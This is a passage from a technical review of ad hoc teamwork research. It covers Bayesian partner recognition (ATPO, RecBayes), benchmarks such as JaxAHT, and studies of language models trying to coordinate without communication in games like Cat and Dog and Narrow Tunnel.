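The table scales average results so that 0 is an agent that acts at random and 100 is an agent that knows the team and the task and sees the full state. The paper gives these percentages for ATPO, and the other agents' percentages are calculated in the same way from its average rewards. Random-Picker has the same library and limited view as ATPO, but at each step it follows the policy of a randomly chosen entry. The Perseus agent also has the limited view, but knows which entry is correct. BOPA has to identify the correct entry, but sees the full state. A few scores exceed 100 because of chance.

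| Domain | Library size | Random-Picker | ATPO | Perseus agent | BOPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 2 to 32 | 37.9 | 89.9 | 97.6 | 97.5 |
| Pursuit, unknown positions | 4 | 42.2 | 87.0 | 94.0 | 100.1 |
| Pursuit, unknown partner | 2 | 91.2 | 96.4 | 97.0 | 101.5 |
| Pursuit, both unknown | 8 | 21.0 | 89.2 | 91.7 | 99.8 |
| Power plant | 2 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 100.4 | not run |
| NTU | 4 | 92.8 | 91.9 | 92.5 | 100.0 |
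| ISR | 3 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 98.9 | 99.4 |
| MIT | 3 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Pentagon | 3 | 72.5 | 92.8 | 99.7 | 96.0 |
| CIT | 3 | 90.3 | 93.7 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| Overcooked | 4 | 87.0 | 83.9 | 99.9 | 83.3 |

ATPO scored between 83.9 and 99.7. On average, the true entry became the most probable after 5 steps, and its probability was about 70% after 10 steps and about 90% after 20. In the hardest domains, it took 10 to 15 steps to become the most probable.

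A larger library made the problem somewhat harder. On the open grid, Ribeiro and colleagues increased the library from 2 to 32 entries and ran 32 trials at each size. ATPO's score fell gradually but stayed above 70.

### Two handicaps that are worse together

In the last three columns, ATPO loses more points than the other two agents combined on four of the maps: CIT, ISR, Pentagon and the open grid. ATPO has a limited view and also has to identify the team and the task, while each of the other agents has only one of these handicaps. On CIT, the agent with a limited view that knows the team and the task scores 99.3, and the agent with a full view that has to identify them scores 99.2. Each loses less than one point, while ATPO loses more than six.

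The likely reason is that the limited view makes it harder both to track the state and to identify the partner and task. An agent that already knows its partner and task only has to track the state. ATPO has to do both from the same observations, and until it has identified the partner and task, it follows the wrong policy on some steps.

BOPA's scores also suggest that hiding the teammates' actions does little harm when the state is visible. In nine of the ten domains where it ran, BOPA scored at least 96 without seeing any actions. *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks*, an earlier version of the ATPO paper, directly compares its method with one that sees the teammate's actions. In Overcooked, both methods identified the teammate in fewer than ten steps on average, and neither cooked significantly more soup than the other. But the state is fully visible in Overcooked, and an agent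 that sees the cook and the onions before and after each step has little to gain from also seeing the cook's actions. How much seeing the actions would help an agent with a limited view remains untested.

The earlier paper shows the value of tracking the probability of every possible state. In a pursuit game set at night, BOPA had a limited view and treated the most probable state as the true one. It did worse than ATPO, and the gap widened as the grid grew and the noise increased.

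### Where recognising the partner made no difference

ATPO's two best scores are weak evidence that it recognises teams. They come from the power plant, where Random-Picker scored 97.7, and from MIT, where Random-Picker matched ATPO. Random-Picker did slightly better than ATPO in NTU and Overcooked. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that identifying the task hardly mattered in MIT and NTU, because the tasks in each library call for similar behaviour. NTU is so easy that even an agent acting at random earned 88 of a possible 98 points.

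The Overcooked results, by contrast, are too noisy to rank the methods. ATPO averaged 25 points and Random-Picker 28, but each agent's scores had a standard deviation of about 65 points across trials. With 32 trials each, the 3-point gap is meaningless, and even the Perseus agent's 14-point lead over ATPO could be luck. Some of the noise probably comes from the library, because one of its four cooks acts at random and may never finish a soup however well the helper plays.

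The best evidence for ATPO comes from pursuit with both the partner and the capture positions unknown. ATPO scored 89, compared with 21 for Random-Picker and 92 for an agent that knew both from the start. ATPO also made large gains over Random-Picker in the open grid and in the version of pursuit where only the capture positions are unknown. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because Random-Picker draws a new entry at every step and can keep changing direction between two destinations. An agent that picked one entry at random and stuck to it would have been a useful comparison.

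The appendix also offers a mathematical guarantee that limits how much value ATPO can lose while it is still unsure which entry is true. This guarantee adds nothing to the experiments. The last step of the proof uses two different values for the same free constant, so the formula does not follow as printed. The limit is also extremely loose. With the settings from the open grid, one of its terms alone is 20 million points, while an agent can earn at most 100 in a trial.

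### What the agents could see in these tests

*Making Friends in the Dark* assumes that the state is always partly hidden, but in Overcooked it is fully visible. The game has 1,730 states, 1,730 possible observations and no noise, and Ribeiro and colleagues confirm in the appendix that each observation is the state. ATPO's formulas then reduce to BOPA's, which explains why the two scored almost the same there (83.9 and 83.3). Ten of the eleven domains therefore test the full set of assumptions.

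The other assumption is that teammates' actions are always hidden. It holds in all eleven domains in that ATPO never receives a record of those actions. But in every domain, the agent can find out where its partner is at least some of the time. On the open grid and the five maps, it sees its partner when they are in neighbouring cells, unless the sensor fails. In pursuit, it can see the cells around it. In Overcooked, it always sees where the cook is standing and what the cook is holding.

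On the open grid, these glimpses are almost the only evidence the agent has. The state consists only of the two agents' positions, so the partner changes nothing except its own location. The agent can tell which destinations are right only by noticing where the partner goes. This makes ATPO more like PLASTIC, which recognised soccer teams by watching where the players moved, than the claim of invisible actions suggests. ATPO's advance is that it copes with long gaps and errors in what the agent sees.

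The power plant differs even more from the warehouse. When the robot moves, it observes only which room it is in. It has to ask the human where they are, and the human answers 80% of the time. These answers are the robot's only evidence about which job the human is doing, so it depends on a simple form of communication.

None of the paper's domains matches the warehouse, where the agent can see its partner's work but not the partner. Only in Overcooked can the agent see the results of its partner's work, such as the onions in the pan, and there it can also see the partner. ATPO's formulas cover the warehouse case, as the shelf example shows, but the experiments do not show how well the method would perform there.

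### Teams that look the same

An ATPO agent can distinguish two entries only if they give different probabilities to what it observes. If entries 1 and 2 give the same probability to every observation, W₁ always equals W₂, and the odds between them never change.

Suppose partner A fills the shelf with probability 0.8 because it is restocking, and partner D fills it equally often because it is setting goods aside for an order. The robot should add boxes if its partner is A and carry boxes to the packing area if its partner is D. It cannot tell the two apart however many readings it takes, so if it starts from even odds, it will switch at random between the two tasks for as long as it works there. If D would put back a box that the robot removed and A would not, the robot could tell them apart by removing one, but ATPO does not look for such actions.

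The reward function doesn't help the agent identify the task either, because it does not appear in the update. On the open grid, the tasks differ only in which cells are the destinations, and neither the states nor the observations include the destinations. The agent can tell the tasks apart only because its partner walks towards the nearest destination, which gives each task its own transition probabilities. The notation in the 2023 paper obscures this by using one set of transition probabilities for all the tasks on the grid. Read literally, it would mean that ATPO's probabilities for the tasks never change from their starting values. Ribeiro's thesis gives each task its own transition probabilities.

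### A partner missing from the library

Every trial in the 2023 tests used a partner and a task from the library. The probabilities pₖ always add up to 1 across the entries, so ATPO cannot assign any probability to the case where none of them is true.

Suppose the real partner behind the shelf is C, which fills it with probability 0.65, and the library still contains only A and B. The sensor will read "full" 62% of the time (0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.1). Each "full" reading multiplies the odds of A against B by 0.74 / 0.34, or about 2.18. Each "empty" reading multiplies them by 0.26 / 0.66, or about 0.39. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a "full" reading adds 0.778 to the log-odds and an "empty" one subtracts 0.932. The average change per step is:

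0.62 × 0.778 − 0.38 × 0.932 ≈ 0.128

After 30 steps, the expected log-odds are about 3.85. This corresponds to odds of 47 to 1, or a probability of 0.98 that the partner is A.

Individual runs vary a lot, and after 30 steps the robot would still favour B in about one in five. But the drift towards A continues, and after 300 steps the robot would, in nearly every run, be almost certain, wrongly, that its partner is A. It would eventually settle on A for any partner that fills the shelf more than about 56% of the time, and on B for any partner that fills it less often.

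Albrecht and colleagues discuss a 1993 result by Kalai and Lehrer, which guarantees that an agent's predictions will eventually become accurate if, roughly, the agent gives some probability to every event that could really happen. A library of A and B doesn't meet this condition when the partner is C, even though A and B could each produce any finite series of readings. In the long run, the share of "full" readings with C will settle at 62%, while A implies 74% and B implies 34%, so the agent has given no probability to what will actually happen.

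A wrong belief does not always lead to wrong actions. If leaving the shelf alone is the best response to both A and C, confusing them does no harm. But if the best response to C were to help with the shelf, the robot would do the wrong thing with growing confidence. Albrecht and colleagues work out conditions under which an agent can still complete its task, or even complete it optimally, with an inaccurate set of candidates. A designer therefore needs a library that contains something close enough to lead to the right behaviour, not an exact model of every possible partner.

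They also propose a statistical test that an agent can run as it works to check whether a candidate's predictions fit what the partner has done. The test uses observed actions, but the same idea would work with the shelf readings. After 100 steps with C, the robot would have about 62 "full" readings, compared with the 74 that A predicts. That gap is 2.7 standard deviations, large enough to raise suspicion. After 30 steps, the gap is only 1.5 standard deviations, but the robot is typically already 98% sure of A, so it would become confident well before it could notice the mistake.

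ATPO also uses Bayes' rule without PLASTIC's softening, so a single observation permanently eliminates any entry under which it had zero probability. Noise protects against this in most of the test domains, because a sensor that sometimes fails makes nearly every observation possible, but this protection is missing when a designer models a partner as perfectly predictable.

### The cost of a bigger library

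The obvious remedy is to add more entries, but each one takes time to prepare. Perseus took an average of 43 seconds to solve a POMDP for the power plant, which has about 100 states, and almost 12 hours for one on the CIT map, which has 4,831. The average for the open grid was 41 minutes, so a library of 32 entries would take about 22 hours if solved one after another. The designer does this only once, and choosing actions afterwards is quick.

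The number of entries in the library can also grow very fast. Pursuit with both the partner and the positions unknown has eight, from four sets of capture positions and two kinds of partner. With three partners, each of either kind, there would be 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that ATPO's workload grows only in proportion to the number of possible teammates and tasks, which is true once the library is complete. But in the thesis, Ribeiro describes the library's growth as exponential and warns that a robot would have to go through a great many teams and tasks to build one.

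ATPO also stores its probabilities in tables with an entry for each state and observation, which rules out inputs such as camera images. Ribeiro's thesis replaces the tables with neural networks in a method called ATLPO, which still keeps a library. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) describes a similar shift in the wider field, from updating probabilities over a fixed set of partner types to training neural networks to summarise a partner's behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues also aimed to scale up with a later method, RecBayes.

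## RecBayes and JaxAHT: known teams and new partners

RecBayes keeps ATPO's way of choosing actions but replaces its hand-built tables with neural networks. A RecBayes agent practises with each team, and Ribeiro and colleagues train a network on the agent's own records to recognise which team and task it faces. This lets the agent work in worlds too large for tables, but its library of teams still contains only those it has already met.

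### From practice records to a classifier

Before deployment, the agent plays many episodes with each combination of team and task. It stores its own actions and observations, and uses the rewards it receives to learn a policy for that combination by trial and error. It finishes with one policy and one labelled set of records per combination.

Ribeiro and colleagues then use the records to train a recurrent network as a classifier. It reads a record one step at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier steps. After each step, it assigns a probability to every combination, and training raises the probability of the correct one. With enough records, the output should approximate the exact Bayesian update that ATPO calculates from its tables.

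When the agent joins a team, it feeds its latest action and observation to the classifier at every step. It then mixes its stored policies in proportion to the resulting probabilities, as ATPO does. The agent never receives the full state or a record of its teammates' actions, during practice or after deployment. It needs rewards only during practice.

Using the agent's own actions as evidence has a possible drawback. In ATPO's update, the probability of the agent's own action cancels out. But a RecBayes agent records its time with each team while learning a policy for that team, so its behaviour differs between the teams' records. The classifier could learn to recognise those differences instead of the team's behaviour. An agent that wrongly judged one team most likely would then act as it used to with that team, which could reinforce the mistake. The published tests do not isolate this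 effect, but it was probably not severe in them, because Ribeiro and colleagues report that the classifier eventually identified every team and task.

### Foraging and hunting on larger grids

Ribeiro and colleagues tested RecBayes in two simulated games: Level-Based Foraging, in which agents coordinate to pick up apples, and Predator-Prey, in which they hunt. The larger version of each game uses a ten-by-ten grid and has 970,200 states, about 200 times as many as ATPO's largest domain. That is the number of ways to place three objects in different cells of the grid, so even a small world can have far more states than anyone has tried to put in ATPO's tables.

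Depending on their team's strategy, members head for the nearest target and ignore obstacles, go for the most valuable target while avoiding each other, or plan how to surround the target. The task assigns each member a side to approach from, such as north or west, though one task leaves this open. The agent had to identify only the team in some experiments, only the task in others, and both in others.

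As in Stone and colleagues' 2010 test, the agent replaced a random teammate, and the experimenters counted the steps until the team finished. Each experiment had 16 trials, repeated for three separately trained versions of every agent that used neural networks. The study included 12,544 trials in total.

The table gives the average number of steps on the larger grid. The informed agent knows the team and task from the start. Both it and RecBayes use policies trained with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns to predict its surroundings and trains on its predictions. The last column rescales RecBayes's result so that an agent acting at random scores 0 and the original teammate scores 1.

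| What the agent must identify | Original teammate | Informed agent | RecBayes | Random agent | RecBayes, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging: task | 9.3 | 21.5 | 33.9 | 411.8 | 0.94 |
| Foraging: team | 11.5 | 15.2 | 25.9 | 230.2 | 0.93 |
| Foraging: both | 10.3 | 18.8 | 35.5 | 339.0 | 0.92 |
| Hunting: task | 12.1 | 16.3 | 59.4 | 457.7 | 0.89 |
| Hunting: team | 42.2 | 20.2 | 18.8 | 271.1 | 1.10 |
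| Hunting: both | 25.0 | 17.9 | 34.4 | 353.0 | 0.97 |

Ribeiro and colleagues call a score above 0.90 near optimal. This version of RecBayes passed that mark in 11 of 12 cases across both grid sizes, and a version using PPO, a simpler learning algorithm, passed it in 10. Because the random agent is so slow, an agent can take much longer than the original teammate and still score high. When RecBayes had to identify both the team and the task in foraging, it scored 0.92 but took about three and a half times as long as the original teammate. Part of that delay isn't due to recognition, since even the informed agent took almost twice as long as the original.

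The classifier identified tasks more easily than teams, but all three scores below 0.90 came from experiments in which only the task was unknown. Ribeiro and colleagues infer that being unsure of the task does more harm than being unsure of the team. This is plausible in these games, because an agent that approaches from the wrong side may block the teammate assigned to that side.

The study has no equivalent of Random-Picker, the agent in the ATPO tests that followed stored policies at random, so it is unclear how much RecBayes gained from recognising its teammates. The high scores for identifying teams may partly mean that one policy works well enough with all three strategies.

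The agent can also sometimes infer its partners' hidden actions. It sees a five-by-five square around itself, including the exact position and identity of each partner in that square. If a partner appears one cell further north than a step ago, the agent can infer that the partner moved north. The agent often lacks this evidence on the ten-by-ten grid, where the square covers at most a quarter of the cells, and the warehouse robot never has it.

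### An unidentified partner and a new one

In all these tests, the agent's partner was unidentified, meaning the agent had practised with it but did not know which of its known partners it was facing. A new partner has no entry in the library. Suppose the warehouse robot's maker has tested it with every older model on the market. The robot faces an unidentified partner if the maker doesn't know which of those models this warehouse uses, and a new partner if the warehouse's robots came out after the tests.

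More evidence helps with an unidentified partner because the probability of the correct entry tends to rise. A new partner has no correct entry, so the evidence can only favour one wrong entry over another, as happened with partner C behind the shelf. The agent then needs a policy that works with partners it has never met, or a way to learn about them while working with them.

Papers use "unseen" and "unknown" for both cases. *ReCoLLAB* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) describes the problem as working with previously unseen teammates, and uses a language model to classify a partner in Overcooked. The model gets a summary of the partner's early behaviour, a description of five types of partner and similar examples from a database. The agent then switches to its stored policy for the type the model picks. The partner always belongs to one of these five types, so it is "unseen" only in the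 sense that the agent doesn't yet know which type it is.

ReCoLLAB identified the right type 77% to 96% of the time, depending on the kitchen. Better recognition did not always lead to higher scores. In one kitchen, ReCoLLAB was right 77% of the time and scored 182 points, while PLASTIC was right 69% of the time and scored 201. Scores varied enough between runs that the difference in score could be due to chance.

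Ribeiro and colleagues state that RecBayes addresses only known teams and tasks. Like ATPO, it cannot represent the possibility that none of them fits.

### What ODITS and PO-GPL see

In two earlier methods, agents with a limited view did work with new partners, but they had more information during training. *Online Ad Hoc Teamwork under Partial Observability* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) presents ODITS, which trains two networks together. The first takes the full state and the teammates' actions as input and compresses them into a short description of how the teamwork is going. The second learns to produce a matching description from only what the agent itself can observe. After training, the agent uses only the second network.

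Gu and colleagues trained 15 distinct partner policies with five learning algorithms, then randomly assigned eight to training and seven to testing. In a hunting game, ODITS caught more prey with the seven new partners than PLASTIC and two other methods that sort partners into types did. The new partners were still similar in kind to the training partners, because the same algorithms had produced both groups.

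ODITS also uses the latest reward as an input during the test. In the hunting game, the team earns 500 points when at least two predators seize the same prey and loses 10 when only one tries. So after each attempt, the agent can tell from the reward whether a partner joined in, even if it did not see the partner act.

PO-GPL is a family of methods for teams whose members come and go. Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues (2023), who developed it, write in *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* that the agent sees the state and the actions of visible teammates only in training. During execution, it has only its own observations and past actions. In the best versions, a recurrent network learns to summarise these well enough for other networks to reconstruct the state and predict what the teammates are doing. Ribeiro and colleagues, however, describe PO-GPL as needing to see teammates'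 actions to identify a team.

Rahman and colleagues tested these methods with teammates that had not appeared in training. In foraging, the two best versions scored 0.76 and 0.80, while PPO, which has no model of its partners, scored 0.03. A third version, which tracked up to ten explicit guesses about the state and the teammates, also beat PPO in foraging but was among the weakest of the PO-GPL methods in every game.

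New partners were much harder to work with in a navigation game where two agents must reach distant destinations at the same time. The best average score was 0.96 with familiar kinds of teammates in teams of varying size, and 0.24 with new ones. This game is closer than foraging to the warehouse problem because the agent often has to judge whether another agent outside its view is about to arrive.

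Ribeiro and colleagues object that letting an agent see everything in training weakens the point of ad hoc teamwork under partial observability. This matters less when a firm builds its own simulated practice partners, because the firm can record everything they do, even though it will never see inside another firm's robot. ODITS and PO-GPL fit that case well, but less so the case RecBayes addresses, where the only available experience comes from working beside other firms' robots.

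### JaxAHT: practice partners and held-out partners

Each of these studies chose its own partners and games, so their scores are hard to compare. *JaxAHT* provides one set of test partners for three games: foraging, Overcooked and the card game Hanabi. Some partners follow handwritten rules, some learned by trial and error, and some imitate people. For the foraging partners, the researchers collected 1,299 usable games from 180 participants.

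The library runs training on graphics chips, which made a large comparison practical. The headline speed-up of about 95 times comes from training 300 copies of one agent, which took 126 minutes on a single chip, compared with an estimated 202 hours for the older code. A single copy ran about 5 times faster, and one method for generating partners ran about 25 times faster.

For most methods, the researchers tried 140 settings on each of five tasks and chose the best using a separate group of partners. They then trained each method five times with those settings and tested it on the held-out partners. Each score is a fraction of the best known result with that partner, so a good agent does not score lower just because its partner is weak.

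No method was consistently best. The strongest overall were ROTATE, FCP and CoMeDi, which differ mainly in how they create practice partners. ROTATE repeatedly searches for partners with which the current agent does much worse than it could. CoMeDi trains partners that play well among themselves but badly with earlier ones, and it guards against deliberate sabotage. FCP simply trains several ordinary teams and keeps copies from different stages of training, so the agent meets both beginners and experts. Its good results suggest that more elaborate methods may owe some of their published advantage to better tuning.

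The researchers also compared PPO with two methods that explicitly model the partner, LIAM and MeLIBA. All three did about equally well in foraging. PPO did clearly better in a small version of Hanabi, while MeLIBA did substantially better in both Overcooked kitchens. The proposed explanation is that Overcooked partners take different roles, so an agent gains a lot from knowing its partner's role. It should fetch plates if its partner handles onions, and vice versa. This fits the results, but both tasks with clear roles come from the same game, so some other feature of Overcooked could be responsible.

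The foraging result seems to conflict with that of Rahman and colleagues, whose partner-modelling methods did far better than PPO with new teammates. Unlike their PPO agent, the one in *JaxAHT* has a memory, so it can learn to model its partner without being explicitly trained to. But memory can't fully explain the conflict, because Rahman and colleagues also tested an agent that estimated the hidden state from past observations without modelling its partners, and it scored only 0.07. The range of partners an agent practises with may matter as much as the method.

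Held-out partners also vary in how new they are to the agent. *JaxAHT*'s test set includes partners trained with CoMeDi and other algorithms that also produce practice partners, so an agent may already be familiar with a test partner's type even if it has never met that particular partner.

For most partners, the researchers estimated the best possible result by training an agent with that partner alone. Agents trained with many partners sometimes beat that estimate. Any method that chooses from a library of best responses may therefore do worse than a good general policy, even when it identifies the partner correctly.

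*JaxAHT* does not test the strict version of ad hoc teamwork, because its agents learn from a shared team reward and, in Hanabi, every player sees what the others play.

### Learning about a partner from a growing record

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent can learn about a new partner during play. In-context reinforcement learning uses a network that reads a growing record of the agent's observations, actions and rewards. The agent should play better as the record gets longer, without further training.

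The agents trained on games with 80 partners that had learned by trial and error, then met four families of handwritten partners. The game was a newer version of Overcooked with a limited view, changing recipes and penalties for wrong deliveries. Each partner kept the same policy throughout, which should have made the partners easier to learn about.

The two main methods, AD and DPT, averaged 8.1 and 7.4 points in familiar kitchens, and an agent that acted at random averaged 7.4. In new kitchens, AD averaged 2.6, DPT 6.9 and the random agent 8.0. Most of the points came from one family of partners that could cook without help. With the least capable family, AD averaged −18 and DPT −23 in one kitchen where the random agent scored zero, probably because they were delivering wrong dishes.

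Scores stayed flat over 100 episodes with the same partner. Larger networks, longer records and a different training method did little to change this. The agents also struggled with held-out partners of the kind they had trained with, so the switch to handwritten partners cannot fully explain the result. In *JaxAHT*, modelling the partner helped in Overcooked. These results suggest that the benefit depends heavily on the method, and that a network given a record of the partnership does not necessarily learn from it.

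Jing and colleagues also tried adding the partner's actions to the record in three kitchens. Average scores rose in five of six comparisons, by at most about four points, and in two of the kitchens both methods still did worse than the random agent. These results are weak evidence about the value of seeing actions in general, because a method that learns almost nothing about its partner cannot make much use of extra information.

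### Has anyone tested all the conditions together?

No published test appears to combine hidden actions at every stage, no reward signal after deployment and partners outside the library. Several come close.

| Method | Partners' actions visible in preparation | Partners' actions visible in the test | Reward used in the test | Partners in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATPO | No, but the designer supplies models of the partners | No | No | In the library |
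| RecBayes | No | No | No | In the library |
| ODITS | Yes | No | Yes | New |
| PO-GPL | Yes | No | No | New |
| AD and DPT, standard versions | No | No | Yes | New |

"Visible" here means that the agent receives a record of the actions. In the RecBayes, ODITS and PO-GPL tests, the agent can still see where nearby partners are and infer some of their actions. All the methods except ATPO also rely on rewards during preparation.

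PO-GPL is the closest test if only the conditions after deployment count. Its agent met new teammates, received no record of their actions and chose its own actions without using the reward. If the agent must also prepare without seeing its practice partners' actions, the closest test with new partners is the one of AD and DPT. Both had the reward to guide them but still did little better than chance.

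## Language models that must coordinate without talking

Unlike AD and DPT, a large language model does not need practice partners, because it can read the rules of a game it has never played and choose an action. It may also share many everyday associations with another company's model, since both learned from human writing. Two studies from 2026 tested whether this helps models settle on the same convention when they cannot discuss it. One found that they failed even in very simple games, and the other found that they often coordinated as well as people.

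### The lever game

The theory of zero-shot coordination starts from the lever game, in which two strangers score only if they pull the same lever. Hu and colleagues begin with ten identical levers worth 1 point each. The players can only choose a lever at random, so they average 0.1 points.

Lowering one lever's payoff to 0.9 makes it stand out. If both players pull it, they get 0.9, about eight times the 0.11 they would average by choosing at random among the other nine.

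The 0.9 lever can be the better choice even if a player isn't sure that its partner will reason this way. Let p be the probability that the partner pulls the 0.9 lever, and suppose it otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. The expected payoff is 0.9 × p for pulling the 0.9 lever and (1 − p) / 9 for pulling any other, so the 0.9 lever is better whenever p is above about 0.11. But with partners trained by self-play, p is close to zero.

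Other-play is a training method that leads agents to choose the 0.9 lever. The designer first lists the game's symmetries, the ways of relabelling it that change nothing important, such as swapping two of the nine levers. The agent then trains with a copy of itself that sees the game under randomly shuffled labels. A private habit such as "always pull lever 3" no longer helps, because the copy's lever 3 is a different lever in each game. An agent that pulls the 0.9 lever with probability q scores an average of 0.9q² + (1 − q)² / 9 in this training, which is highest when q is 1.

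Other-play also helped in Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Agents trained by ordinary self-play averaged 24 of 25 points with themselves and 2.5 with separately trained agents. One of them gave a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-play raised the average with separately trained agents to 15.3. Adding an extra training task raised it to 17.7 without other-play and 22.1 with it. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.8 points with an other-play agent and 9.2 with a self-play agent.

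*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) uses Hanabi to criticise the form of ad hoc teamwork in which an agent prepares for any partner that does well in self-play. Few policies that score well in self-play are suitable for playing with strangers, so an agent could prepare for many of them and still fail to understand the next partner it meets.

Other-play can leave players with more than one equally good policy. Treutlein and colleagues describe a two-round lever game in which each player sees the other's first choice. If the players match in the first round, they can both repeat their choice in the second or both switch. The two policies score equally well under other-play, but a player that repeats will not match one that switches.

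### What words add

Hu and colleagues contrast these games, whose levers have no names, with the well-known question of where to meet a friend after losing each other in New York City. People answer such questions by looking for a focal point, a choice that stands out to everyone involved. Focal points usually depend on names and shared background, which zero-shot coordination deliberately leaves out.

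A language model normally gets a game as text, so every option has a name or a number. These labels give two models something extra to coordinate on, but also more ways to disagree.

### Cat and Dog

Hayler and colleagues examined the problem most closely in a game called Cat and Dog. Alice and Bob are on opposite sides of a wall, and Alice sees either a cat or a dog on her side. She can turn on a light on Bob's side, leave it off, give up 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal too, or end the game and take 1 point. If the game continues, Bob either guesses the animal or declines to guess and takes half a point. A correct guess wins 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The players share all gains and losses.

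If they could talk beforehand, they would agree on whether the light means "cat" or "dog" and get 10 points every time. Without an agreement, Alice can remove the wall and guarantee 10 − 5 = 5 points.

Let p be the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intended. If he always guesses, signalling earns an average of 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10, which is more than 5 only if p is above 75%. If the two conventions are equally likely, the average is zero.

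The threshold is higher if Bob is cautious. If he declines to guess half the time, signalling is better than removing the wall only when p is above 97.5%. If he declines more than about 53% of the time, Alice should remove the wall even if he would always read the light correctly.

Pairs of models from different companies scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other" and that a guaranteed 5 was very safe. It turned on the light anyway, reasoning that an action usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2 interpreted the light as an "active warning", guessed dog, and lost the pair 10 points. It did not mention the option of taking half a point in its reasoning.

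The researchers also put each model in the same situation 100 times. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so the light carried no information. Two models that are weaker at mathematics and coding, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually made the right choice in both roles, removing the wall as Alice and declining to guess from the light as Bob.

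### Nine games and two kinds of agent

Cat and Dog is one of nine small games that each isolate one difficulty. Hayler and colleagues tested two kinds of agent on them. A text agent reads the rules and the current situation and chooses one action at a time. A code agent writes a program for both players in advance, and the researchers pair its Alice with another program's Bob. Five models wrote programs: Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. To limit costs, only Grok and GPT-5.2 played all nine games as text agents, each paired with a copy of itself.

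The table shows how often these text agents failed, meaning they scored at or below a threshold, such as zero in Cat and Dog.

| Game | What the players must do | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Signal or reveal an animal | 53% | 9% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Build up a signalling convention over ten rounds | 4% | 16% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, permuted | Do the same when Bob cannot see which button Alice pressed | 8% | 14% |
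| Tiny Hanabi | Signal a card using the one best convention | 23% | 10% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Choose between two equally good conventions and a safe option | 21% | 20% |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it | 14% | 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | Swap ends in a tunnel with room for one in the middle | 0% | 2% |
| Matrix Game | Match on one of many good cells in a grid | 34% | 22% |
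| Permuted Levers | Match on one of five levers that each player sees numbered differently | 2% | 2% |

Hayler and colleagues conclude that both models had high failure rates in seven of the nine games, all except Narrow Tunnel and Permuted Levers. This standard is strict, since it counts Grok's 4% in Ad-Hoc Conventions as high, but the games are simple enough that a reliable agent should hardly ever fail. Even when a model succeeded, it could be inefficient. In Narrow Tunnel, players lose more points the longer they take, and GPT-5.2 lost about nine on average, while the best programs lost five. Each model played with itself, so the results show that having the same model on both sides is not enough for reliable coordination, but they do not measure how often models from different companies fail.

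In Cat and Dog, the code agents' programs averaged 9.75 points when the same program controlled both players and −0.51 when the two players used programs from different models. The prompt included a warning that the programs would be paired with independently written ones and that incompatible conventions were a common cause of failure.

In Narrow Tunnel, which Hayler and colleagues based on the Waymo standoff that Foerster posted, two sensible programs can fail together. Claude's program tells the player heading right to wait, while GPT-5.2's gives that player priority. If Claude's program controls the player heading right and GPT-5.2's controls the other, both wait. If the programs switch players, both try to enter the middle at once and neither moves.

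Many programs relied on a natural order for the words in the game, but the order differed between programs. In Cat and Dog, some paired "cat" with "on" because each seemed to come first in its pair. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which pairs "cat" with "off". Putting the animals in alphabetical order fails if one agent reads the rules in German, where *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

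Labels did let agents coordinate in some games. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, most programs paired action A with card 1 and action C with card 2. Pairs of programs from different models averaged 9.5 out of 10, while an agent that ignored labels would have taken the safe option, worth 8. Text agents from four companies also did about as well as people in Hint-Guess, where one player shows a card to point the other to a similar one.

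In another game, one lever paid slightly more than the rest, at 1.01 points, and a different lever was described as having a big red arrow on it. Choosing either lever would work if both players used the same rule. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six of its programs, while Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose the one with the higher payoff.

### Copies, newer models and more reasoning

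A model that knows its partner is a copy of itself might do better to signal. If it has a stable idea of what the light should mean, the copy will have the same idea, and the pair will get 10 points instead of 5. Gemini 3 Pro coordinated with itself this way by consistently using the light to mean "cat".

GPT-5.2 normally removed the wall about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when the researchers told it that it was playing with an identical copy. In that case it gave up a guaranteed 5 points to turn on the light, and it did so whichever animal it saw, so the light gave its partner no information. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think also removed the wall less often when they saw a dog, about 50% of the time instead of more than 95%.

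Copies of the same model can still benefit from sharing preferences when a game doesn't require one copy to interpret the other. In an example from *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), two copies both choose option A and earn 3 and 2 points. If they had randomised according to a standard game-theory solution, they would have averaged 1.2 each.

More reasoning had mixed effects in Cat and Dog. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 to 0.9 as its reasoning effort went from low to high, because it more often concluded that its partner would share its convention. Among newer models, the same increase in effort raised the rate of removing the wall from 0% to 74% for Claude Opus 5, from 26% to 49% for Grok 4.5, and from 6% to 11% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

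GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore much worse at this than the older GPT-5.2, despite being more capable overall. Among Google's models, the newer one did better. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 5 in all 20 of its games as Alice, the result of removing the wall, whereas Gemini 3 Pro had relied on the light. A developer therefore can't assume that an upgrade will make an agent better at working with strangers.

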